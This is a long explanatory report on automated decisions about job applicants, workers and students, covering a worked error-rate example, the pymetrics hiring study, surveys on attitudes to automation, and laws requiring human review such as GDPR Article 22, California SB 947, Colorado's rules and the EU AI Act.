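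### A machine that makes fewer mistakes

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake, it may be hard to tell which decision-maker is better. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for a job, 800 from a larger group and 200 from a smaller one, and 40% of each group would do it well. A human and a machine each assess all 1,000 applicants.

| Mistakes | Human | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
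| Rejects suitable people in the larger group (320 people) | 48 (15%) | 16 (5%) |
| Rejects suitable people in the smaller group (80 people) | 12 (15%) | 24 (30%) |
| Accepts unsuitable people (600 people) | 90 (15%) | 60 (10%) |
| Total | 150 | 100 |

The machine makes a third fewer mistakes than the human and rejects 40 suitable people instead of 60. But it doubles the risk of rejection for suitable people in the smaller group, to six times the risk for suitable people in the larger group.

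The machine is better if every mistake counts the same. But if rejecting a suitable person in the smaller group counts *w* times as much as any other mistake, the human's total becomes 138 + 12*w* and the machine's 76 + 24*w*, so the human is better only if *w* is above about 5.2. That threshold falls to about 2.7 if accepting unsuitable people does no harm, perhaps because the firm can end a trial period early. What *w* should be can't be worked out from the table.

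Huq would say the firm should fix the machine, since returning the decision to the human means more mistakes. That is sensible if the firm can do it. But Huq also accepts that developers generally cannot equalise all the common measures of error between groups at once, so someone has to decide which inequality to tolerate.

The comparison changes again when many employers buy the same machine. Suppose the 400 suitable people each apply to five firms. If every firm has its own human assessor, and the assessors' mistakes are independent, they will make about 300 wrongful rejections, spread over some 220 people. The chance that all five firms reject a given suitable person is 0.15⁵, about 1 in 13,000. If all five firms use the machine, there are only 200 wrongful rejections, but the same 40 people are rejected by every firm.

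A supporter of the better-decision view has to say whether to count mistakes or the people who suffer them, and whether five rejections of one person are worse than one rejection each for five people. It also matters which human the machine must outperform. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Cox quotes, would compare the machine with the average person it would replace. A worker with an unusually fair manager could reasonably object.

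### The same difficulties in real hiring

Problems like these two appear in the records of pymetrics, an American company that screened job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and appetite for risk. A model for each job compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees and either recommended them or did not. Employers typically rejected the people it did not recommend.

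American regulators use the "four-fifths rule" to look for discrimination. They suspect it when a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group and the gap is statistically significant. Across all jobs, pymetrics's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9, which passes. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each job separately, 10.6% of the jobs failed the test for Black applicants, and those jobs had received about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications. The overall figure did not show this disparity, which existed even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model.

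The researchers also found that the models rejected some people everywhere they applied. Of those who applied for ten jobs, 4% were recommended for none, more than if the decisions had been independent. An applicant could play the games only once in 330 days, so one bad session could count against them at several firms. The finding fits a prediction in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that the more components hiring systems share, the more often they will reject the same people.

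For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections followed the pattern expected of independent decisions. This only loosely supports the worked example's assumption about human assessors, because some of the companies probably used screening software too.

When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But people apply for only some jobs. The researchers estimated that applicants who looked for similar jobs would need 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. They did not test whether pymetrics's games predict good work, so it is unknown how many of these rejections were mistakes.

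Some theorists doubt that shared software does much harm overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up jobless whether or not firms share an algorithm, though sharing one probably changes which people they are. A candidate rejected by one firm can also still be hired by another that uses the same algorithm, because once the best-ranked candidates take jobs, the other firms choose from those who remain.

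This is a good reply to anyone who expects shared software to raise unemployment. But it does not address Creel and Hellman's argument, as described in *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair to them even when overall accuracy is high.

Employers may also lose by sharing an algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that take turns to hire their favourite remaining candidate, using either a common algorithm or their own less accurate judgement. When all the firms use the algorithm, they can hire weaker staff than if they had used their own judgement. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a later model in which sharing can leave firms worse off but applicants better off on average.

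### Whether people mind a machine judging them

Public opinion cannot settle what institutions owe people. But if machine judgement distresses people, supporters of the better-decision view have to count that distress as a harm. Coglianese's prediction also depends on whether people's objections fade as machines improve.

Some people object to algorithmic decisions on principle. Huq cites a 2018 study of perceived fairness by Binns and colleagues, which reported that "the very idea" of an algorithm making an important decision from past data seemed unfair. Huq also cites research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, which found that people defer more willingly to officials who they feel have treated them fairly, although other researchers have since challenged the evidence. On the other side, Huq mentions users of the therapy chatbot Woebot who found it easier to talk to because they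 did not feel judged, though it probably helped that Woebot had no power to dismiss or fail them.

*Performance or Principle*, a 2025 working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School, tries to separate objections that better technology could remove from those that would remain. Its abstract, reprinted in part in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), describes an American survey with quotas to match the census, which covered 940 occupations and yielded 23,570 ratings. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, puts the number of respondents at 2,357, which works out at ten ratings each.

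The respondents accepted automation for about 30% of occupations with the AI available at the time. When the researchers asked them to imagine AI that was better and cheaper than a human, the figure rose to 58%. Between 94% and 96% of respondents approved of AI as a tool to support human workers.

Objections therefore shrink when people imagine a more capable machine. It is hard to say how much of the change is due to accuracy, because the imagined AI was also cheaper. The result also does not show that people morally object to automating the other 42% of occupations. According to seminar slides from Victoria University of Wellington, respondents still ruled out automation as morally repugnant in only a narrow set of occupations. Friis and Riley connect these jobs with lasting beliefs about dignity, care and meaning.

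The survey gives both sides some support. Most resistance seems to be about performance, as Huq and Coglianese would expect, but a smaller part remains even if the machine would perform better. However, the survey asked about whole occupations, not particular judgements. Someone who wants children to have human teachers may not mind software marking their spelling tests, and someone happy to see warehouse work automated may still want a person to decide on dismissals.

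The near-universal approval of AI as a support also needs careful interpretation. The HBS AI Institute, summarising the study for businesses, recommends keeping people in morally sensitive tasks and presenting AI as an addition to human work instead of a replacement. An employer could follow the advice about presentation by calling its dismissal software an aid to managers. Workers might then object less, even if managers approved every dismissal the software proposed.

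## Laws that forbid a decision by machine alone

Since 1978 legislators, first in Europe and later elsewhere, have tried to stop organisations from leaving serious decisions about people to a machine alone. Calling dismissal software an aid to managers does not make the dismissals lawful, though it may calm a workforce. Legislators have mostly stayed out of the moral dispute over whether a machine can wrong someone even when it decides correctly. Their difficulty has been practical, because an organisation can satisfy a rule that requires only some human involvement by having someone sign off on the machine's decision.

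### Why unions want such laws and business groups resist them

Supporters usually begin with how little workers know about the software that judges them. Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026), a Finnish newspaper report on union lobbying in Brussels, says that a worker may not know what the software looks at or how to change its conclusion, and that in the worst cases the supervisor cannot explain it either. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release on a California bill, says employers are motivated by raising productivity and cutting costs. If the law requires a person, the worker can tell someone that, for example, the scanner was broken. The employer also loses some of the saving, since software can send 300 dismissal letters for almost the same cost as one, but having a manager look into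 each case adds to the cost of every dismissal.

People can support these laws without believing that managers judge better than machines. Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision is hard for a worker to use, because only the employer and the software's developer are likely to know the error rates. Any worker can understand and ask the simpler question of whether a person looked at the case, though the employer may not answer honestly.

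Opponents mostly complain that such laws cover too much. Hoff (2025) reported in *Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* that California's legislature had passed SB 7, the first "No Robo Bosses Act", in September 2025 despite opposition from business groups. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. In his veto message, he accepted that some uses of this software can harm workers, but objected that the bill put "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even the most harmless tools. He also wanted to see how well the state's new privacy regulations worked before adding to them.

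Business groups have made similar objections in Colorado, whose new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, warned that vague wording could disrupt routine employment decisions and leave firms with different rules in every state. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained for the US Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no cost estimates for its draft rules, and asked for at least twelve months to comply.

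Legislators can address many of these drafting objections with narrower wording or a later start date, but no change in wording can resolve Huq's objection that people may make more mistakes than the machine.

### From a French law of 1978 to the GDPR

France's data-protection law of January 1978 followed a public outcry over SAFARI, a government plan to link files on citizens through a single identity number. Under its second article, courts could not base decisions that involved judging human behaviour on an automated profile of someone's personality. Public authorities and private organisations could use such a profile in these decisions, but not as their only basis.

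The rule for courts was an absolute ban. Most later laws derive from the weaker rule for everyone else and, like it, depend on the word "only" or "solely".

Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the weaker rule to every member state. It gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, such as their performance at work, reliability or conduct. While the directive was still a draft, the European Commission warned that a computer's result can look so objective that officials give it too much weight and abdicate their own responsibility. Article 15 did little to prevent this automation bias, because a decision that an official made personally did not rest "solely" on automated processing, even if the official gave the computer's result far too much weight.

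The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ...", if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Unlike the directive's Article 15, it also covers processing that doesn't evaluate someone. A dismissal has legal effects because it ends a contract. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities treat losing a job opportunity or a university place as significant too. A failed final examination would probably qualify, but a mark on one piece of homework is unlikely to.

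Article 22 has three exceptions:

- *Contract.* An organisation may let a machine decide alone if this is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person. The authorities' guidelines give the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically find suitable candidates without first sifting them automatically.
- *Law.* EU or national law may authorise the decision, as long as it also protects the person's rights. A state school or examining body would normally need this exception.
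- *Explicit consent.* The person may agree. This exception is of little use to employers, because the authorities doubt that workers can freely refuse their employer.

An organisation that relies on contract or consent to decide by machine alone must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A human may therefore become involved only after the machine has rejected the person, and only if the person asks. Stricter limits apply to the use of sensitive data, such as data on health or union membership. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

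Article 22 is thus weaker than a red line, since a practical need or the person's agreement can override it. It is also easy to evade if any human contact with the case counts as human involvement. To prevent this, the authorities' guidelines require that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the machine's output does not count as human involvement.

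People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025. In the case, a mobile-phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court said the company that ran the check had to explain how it had actually used the customer's data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A rejected job applicant could ask whether two more years of experience would have made a difference.

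### When a score is already a decision

A firm that buys scores from another company can claim that its own staff make the decisions, while the company that sells the scores can claim that it decides nothing. The Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and said the bank had made the decision.

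The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned in three steps.

1. "Decision" is a broad term, which can include the result of calculating how likely someone is to repay.
2. SCHUFA's software calculated this probability by profiling, without a person.
3. According to the German court that referred the case, a low enough score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost every case, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

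The court also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank were treated as the only decision-maker, the applicant could have asked only the bank for an explanation, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court confirmed that Article 22 is a ban that organisations must obey even if nobody complains. National law could still authorise credit scoring, though the court seriously doubted that the German provision did so validly.

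The same reasoning could apply to hiring. If a company sold a test like pymetrics's in the EU today, and employers followed it as closely, its recommendation might count as the decision, even if a recruiter signed every rejection letter. However, the court did not define "draws strongly", so national courts have to work out what qualifies. A bank that follows the score in almost every case clearly draws strongly on it, but a recruiter who gives a score the same weight as an interview may not.

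### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

The appeal court in Amsterdam had already examined what a human reviewer must do. On 4 April 2023 it ruled in cases that drivers, supported by the App Drivers and Couriers Union, had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. Uber argued that specialist staff had investigated before each closure, and a lower court accepted this in 2021.

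The appeal court, however, found that Uber had failed to show that its staff's part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. It noted that nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers about the accusations. An employer in Amazon's position would probably fail on the same ground if it could show only that supervisors were able to override the software, not that they had weighed the cases.

The court also treated some routine steps in the companies' software as automated decisions under Article 22, including how Uber matched drivers with passengers and set fares. A single bad match matters little to a driver, but thousands of these decisions together affect the driver's income. Ola gave each driver a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile, which affected the work the driver received. The companies had to explain how these systems worked.

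These rulings make Article 22 stronger than its wording suggests, but enforcing it takes a lot of effort. The drivers needed a union, a campaign group and more than two years of litigation to find out what had happened in their own cases. This is a reason to put the burden of proof on employers from the start.

### Britain's reform and a proposed change in the EU

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now let a machine alone make most significant decisions, even if none of the three exceptions applies. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. Data-protection law would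 therefore allow a British warehouse to let software dismiss someone for slow scanning, but would impose much tighter limits if the software used the worker's medical records. Employment law on unfair dismissal still applies in both cases.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which writes the authorities' view of rubber-stamping into law. British law now defines decisions by machine alone more clearly, but it forbids fewer of them.

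The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify digital laws. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which a machine may decide alone. An organisation could also rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. For example, a firm that uses software to reject 30 of its 40 applicants would currently struggle to show that this was necessary, since someone could read 40 applications in a day. Under the Commission's wording, that objection would no longer defeat the firm's claim.

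Governments outside Europe have adopted parts of the idea, but the rights they grant differ widely. In China, people may refuse a decision made by software alone if it has a major influence on their rights and interests. Private organisations in Quebec must tell people about a fully automated decision and let them put their case to a member of staff who can review it. Brazil's 2018 law originally gave people the right to a review by a natural person, but later changes removed those words, so another program could conduct the review.

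### Platform workers and the Quality Jobs Act

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 comes closer than any other current employment law to an absolute ban on decisions by machine alone. Any decision to restrict, suspend or close the account of someone who works through a digital platform, end their contract, or do them equivalent harm "shall be taken by a human being", with no exception for consent or contractual necessity. The rule covers couriers and drivers whether they are employees or self-employed.

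The directive also includes rules meant to keep human oversight from becoming a formality. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems, and those staff need the competence, training and authority to override an automated decision. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part.

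Lighter duties apply to decisions that software only supports. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and can speak to a contact person about it. If a platform closes an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must give a reasoned reply within two weeks. Platforms also may not, for example, process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or use data to predict whether someone will join a union.

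Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. On that day the Commission urged them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). In a country that has missed the deadline, couriers cannot yet fully rely on the rules against a private platform.

A courier who collects parcels from a warehouse therefore has, or should soon have, a firmer right to a human decision than the employee who packed them. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that the Platform Work Directive, the GDPR and the AI Act each protect some workers, but even together do not cover every algorithmic management tool used in conventional jobs. They add that data-protection law is the wrong way to address much of what workers complain about, because an employer can handle data lawfully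 and still set an unreasonable quota. Having a person check each dismissal against such a quota will not help much either.

The Commission intends to fill some of these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act, which is to include a chapter on algorithmic management. As of 30 November 2026 it had not proposed the act, though its vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped it would do so in early December. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to guarantee independent human review and to keep employers responsible for software they buy. They also want unions to bargain over such systems before employers install them. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains.

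Unions are not confident that they will get all this. Susanna Salovaara, who heads the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, told Demokraatti that the political climate could weaken the new rules.

### California's "solely" and "primarily"

After the veto of SB 7, McNerney introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, on 2 February 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")*, 2026). The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it (California Legislature, bill analysis, 2026). Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. McNerney's office had described it as the first law of its kind in the United States.

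SB 947's changes from SB 7 follow the governor's objections fairly closely. SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal, while SB 7 would have made employers notify workers about automated systems used in hiring and promotion too. The new bill also dropped advance notice, which Newsom had apparently called too burdensome, and required notice only after an employer had used the software in a decision, according to Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings and 90-day notice* (2026). As McNerney introduced it, the bill also banned tools for predicting workers' future behaviour, such as whether they will resign or break the rules.

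CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) describes two tests in the bill the legislature passed. Employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely "primarily" on one, they must give the worker a notice and a human review, and the worker can ask for their own data.

The reviewer must also use relevant evidence from outside the system. SB 7 had listed examples, including managers' evaluations, the personnel file, the worker's actual work and interviews with witnesses. A reviewer considering the case of a slow packer might learn from the shift supervisor that the conveyor belt had jammed. This requirement is more useful than asking someone to think independently, because an inspector can later check whether the file contains anything besides the software's report.

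The word "primarily" is the law's weak point. An employer who gives the software's rating 40% of the weight and each of two managers' opinions 30% could argue that it does not rely primarily on the software and so owes the worker nothing under the law. Yet if the managers saw the rating before forming their opinions, it may have determined far more than 40% of the outcome. Workers will also find it hard to win disputes over this word because the employer knows much better than they do how it reached its decision.

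California has a second set of rules under its privacy law, which apply from 1 January 2027 and also cover hiring and education. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains that they apply only when software "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that no human is involved. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets this standard, the business generally has to offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

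A business need not offer the opt-out for software that only assesses whether someone can do the job or the course, if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This exemption comes close to the better-decision view, since a hiring or admissions test that works well enough needs no human alternative. The rules also leave out smaller firms. They cover a company only if it has annual revenue of about $28 million or more, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Most schools and universities are not covered either, because the privacy law applies to businesses run for profit.

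### Colorado's presumption about scores

Colorado does not forbid any decision by machine alone. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law on 14 May 2026, lets an employer use software to reject every applicant. The employer must disclose this, correct wrong data and offer a human review afterwards. The law is relevant here because it covers many more decisions than those made "solely" or "primarily" by machine.

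The law applies when software "materially influences" a consequential decision, including one about a job, pay, or access to education. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. A score that someone reads and takes seriously can be enough. CCIA objected that this threshold is far lower than California's. Calculators, spell-checkers, routine scheduling, and "classroom personalization" are exempt.

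But an applicant would struggle to prove that a score influenced a recruiter, and the recruiter may not know either. The legislature allowed the attorney general to address this problem with presumptions, and the choice of presumption became the main dispute over the rules. In August 2026 the attorney general's office published two possible standards and asked which people preferred. According to Byte Back (2026), a blog on privacy law, the standards differed mainly in how much an employer would have to show to prove that its staff had judged independently. Crenshaw wanted a narrower presumption in the next draft, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center reports that it and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

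The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the central provision. If software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer looks at it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence about whoever decided:

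- they independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output;
- they had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- they had the authority and the expertise to make their own judgement.

Evidence that the employer has overruled the software also helps. In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the manager can probably rebut it with a record of the interviews and the reading. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

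This means a Colorado employer needs to have evidence ready of what its reviewers did. In the Amsterdam cases, drivers had to go to court before Uber had to give any such evidence. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, cannot recall anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had chosen a candidate, though firms have long measured how fast recruiters work. Evidence that reviewers disagreed with the software is less informative than it looks, because a firm with very accurate software would have few reasons to overrule it, and a firm could easily overrule some unimportant recommendations for the record.

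If the employer rebuts the presumption, the tool falls outside the law for that decision and the applicant has none of the law's rights. Otherwise, the employer must tell a rejected applicant within 30 days what the decision was and what part the software played. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require this explanation to be specific. An employer might have to explain that it gave an automated score the same weight as the interviewers' scores. "Internal standards" would not count as a reason. If the software had inferred an applicant's social class from their address and past jobs, the employer would have to say so.

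Applicants can then have factual errors corrected, as Catherine Taylor needed, but not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also ask for a "meaningful human review". The statute requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to change the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". Staney reports that under the adopted rules, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI may not assist the reviewer. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August draft also called for a reviewer who, where feasible, was independent of the original decision-maker and did not work under them.

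However, the employer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company that rejects 20,000 applicants a year could argue that it cannot reconsider them all. These applicants are the most likely to have been rejected by software alone.

The law gives students less protection than it gives applicants and workers. It covers access to education and educational opportunities, and the August draft gives the example of a university that cuts a student's scholarship. A failed entrance examination would probably count, but an ordinary essay mark probably would not unless it denied the student an educational opportunity. Schools and universities subject to the federal law on student records can also use their existing complaint and appeal procedures instead of setting up a new review.

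Enforcement looks limited. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and usually has to give the organisation 60 days to fix the problem first, if it can be fixed. The legislature set aside $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, assuming it would take two-fifths of one full-time post.

The courts may further delay Colorado's new law. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 over the state's earlier AI law, which had never taken effect, and the US Department of Justice joined the challenge. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, links this to a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. A federal court suspended enforcement on 27 April. The new law removed the duties on discrimination that xAI had mainly attacked, so many of the company's claims no longer apply, according to the National Law Review. But Staney reports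 that enforcement remains on hold until two weeks after the judge rules, and that the November rules are not yet final.

### The laws compared

| Law | Who is covered | Which decisions | What triggers the rule | What the human must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone whose personal data fall under EU law | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision "solely" by machine, including a score on which someone else "draws strongly" | Make the decision, unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, intervene on request |
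| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Anyone whose personal data fall under UK law | The same | "No meaningful human involvement" | Intervene on request; with sensitive data, usually make the decision |
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms, employed or self-employed | Restricting, suspending or closing an account, ending a contract, or equivalent harm | The decision itself, whatever part software plays | Make the decision, explain it, and answer a request for review within two weeks |
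| California privacy rules | People dealing with larger businesses, including applicants and workers | Providing or denying work, education, housing, credit or health care | Software "substantially replaces" human decision-making | Hear an appeal, unless the business offers an opt-out or is exempt |
| California SB 947 | Workers in California | Discipline and dismissal | Relying "solely" on software (forbidden) or "primarily" on it (allowed with duties) | Review the output together with evidence from outside the system |
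| Colorado SB26-189 | Applicants, workers, students and other consumers | Access to work, pay, education and other important services | Software "materially influences" the decision, which the November rules presume if the employer saw a score | Reconsider an adverse decision on request, where commercially reasonable |

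## How the EU AI Act sorts uses by risk

The laws compared above apply once someone makes a decision about a person, and most of them depend on how much a human contributed to that decision. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies before a decision is made. It regulates software according to its developer's intended use and sets stricter requirements for uses that could do more harm.

### The Commission's case for grading by risk

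The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online introduction to the law, says that most AI systems pose little or no risk and can help with many social problems. A few can do serious harm, and the Commission thinks older laws give too little protection against it. One example is hiring, where it is hard to tell whether an applicant was treated unfairly if nobody can find out why a system rejected them. The Commission therefore wants the law to leave most uses alone, ban the few that clearly threaten people's safety, livelihoods or rights, and attach conditions to the sensitive uses in between.

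The Act's conditions on developers can also prevent some of the harm before anyone has to complain, an advantage that the Commission does not stress. Someone who relies on the GDPR usually has to discover that a machine rejected them and then complain.

The Act also has a commercial aim. Its first article combines protecting fundamental rights with promoting the "uptake" of trustworthy AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that high-risk uses are not prohibited, and that the conditions on them should encourage people to adopt AI in sensitive areas. The Commission wants to make AI safe to use in some decisions from which supporters of a red line would exclude it.

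| Tier | At work | At school or university |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned | Inferring workers' emotions from their faces or voices | Inferring students' emotions in the same way |
| High-risk | Recruiting and selecting people; deciding on terms of work, promotion or dismissal; allocating tasks by behaviour or personal traits; monitoring and evaluating performance | Deciding who gets a place; evaluating what students have learnt; assessing what level of education someone can enter; detecting cheating in tests |
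| Allowed if disclosed | A chatbot that answers questions about holiday leave | A chatbot that explains entry requirements |
| Largely free | Software that books desks | A spell-checker |

### Bans that affect workers and students

The Act bans nine practices, eight of them since February 2025. The ninth ban, on software that makes sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse, took effect on 2 December 2026. Safeguards do not make a banned practice legal, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Three of the bans concern judgements about people.

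The most relevant ban forbids AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines from February 2025 limit this ban to software that uses biometric data, such as a face or a voice. If the sentiment software in the British call centres that Pannini and Benassi surveyed infers workers' anger from their voices, it would be illegal in the EU. Software that looked for anger in a written transcript of the same call would probably be legal, though high-risk if the employer used it to evaluate the worker. The Commission also reads the exceptions narrowly, so an employer may not justify scanning its staff for signs of burnout as a health measure.

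Legislators banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools because people express emotions so differently across cultures and situations that software reads them unreliably, and because workers and students are in a weak position to object. Better technology could make the readings reliable, but workers and students would still find it hard to object.

The Act also bans some social scoring. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The rating is illegal if it leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. An employer who rejected applicants because of a score based on their unpaid fines and quarrels with neighbours would risk breaking this rule.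 An ordinary performance score that affects a bonus would usually be legal. But someone has to judge whether the consequence is proportionate, and an outright ban is supposed to make such judgments unnecessary.

The Act also bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime if they rely "solely" on profiling or on personality traits. Here "solely" refers to the evidence, whereas in the GDPR it refers to the human's part in the decision. A developer therefore cannot avoid the ban by having a person sign off on the prediction, but might avoid it by adding another kind of evidence. Police software that predicts reoffending "not solely" from profiling is on the high-risk list instead. The ban's wording is not limited to the police, so a shop that used personality tests to predict which cashiers will steal would also have to consider it.

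### The high-risk uses

Annex III of the Act lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas, including education and employment. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the list. A provider can exempt a listed system that does only minor or preparatory work, but never one that profiles people.

The employment entries would cover most of what Amazon's software did, from monitoring workers' pace to ending their contracts, and they protect freelancers and platform workers as well as employees. Software that allocates tasks is listed only if it does so based on individual behaviour or personal traits. A program that assigns a nurse to a night shift to fill a gap would therefore not be high-risk, but one that saved the best shifts for the most punctual nurses would be. In education, the list covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes. The European Commission includes software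 that proposes grades counting towards a final mark, but excludes language apps that students choose to use independently.

The Act applies only to "AI systems", which infer from their input how to produce an output. A scanner that compares pencil marks with an answer key probably does not qualify. Software that counts parcels and issues a warning whenever the total falls below a fixed quota may not qualify either. If it doesn't, an employer could dismiss people by a crude automatic rule without having any duties under the Act, although the GDPR would still apply.

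### What providers and deployers must do

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must set up a process to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, make sure the system keeps logs, and tell deployers how to use it. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. These duties resemble Huq's idea of a well-calibrated machine decision, but Huq proposed a right for the person, while the Act mostly makes the provider answerable to a regulator.

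Human oversight is a duty for both provider and deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation;
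- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

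Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between provider and deployer. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling reviewers to stay aware of the bias. But a provider can only put a warning on the screen, while the employer, as deployer, decides how much time a recruiter has for each applicant. The employer's duty to provide "necessary support" might include allowing enough time, but the Act sets no minimum.

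Employers must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before they start using a high-risk system. Deployers must also tell people, including job applicants and students, if such a system is used to make decisions about them. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, a summary by the Austrian regulator, confirms that this duty applies even when the system only supports the decision. These rules do not give workers a veto. A works council keeps any right to consultation it already has, as Recital 92 makes clear, but the Act does not create a new one.

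Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system. Article 27 requires them to set out who will be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must send the results to the authorities. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It therefore covers a state university that marks examinations by AI or a city council that uses AI to screen job applicants, but not a supermarket chain that screens 100,000 applicants a year.

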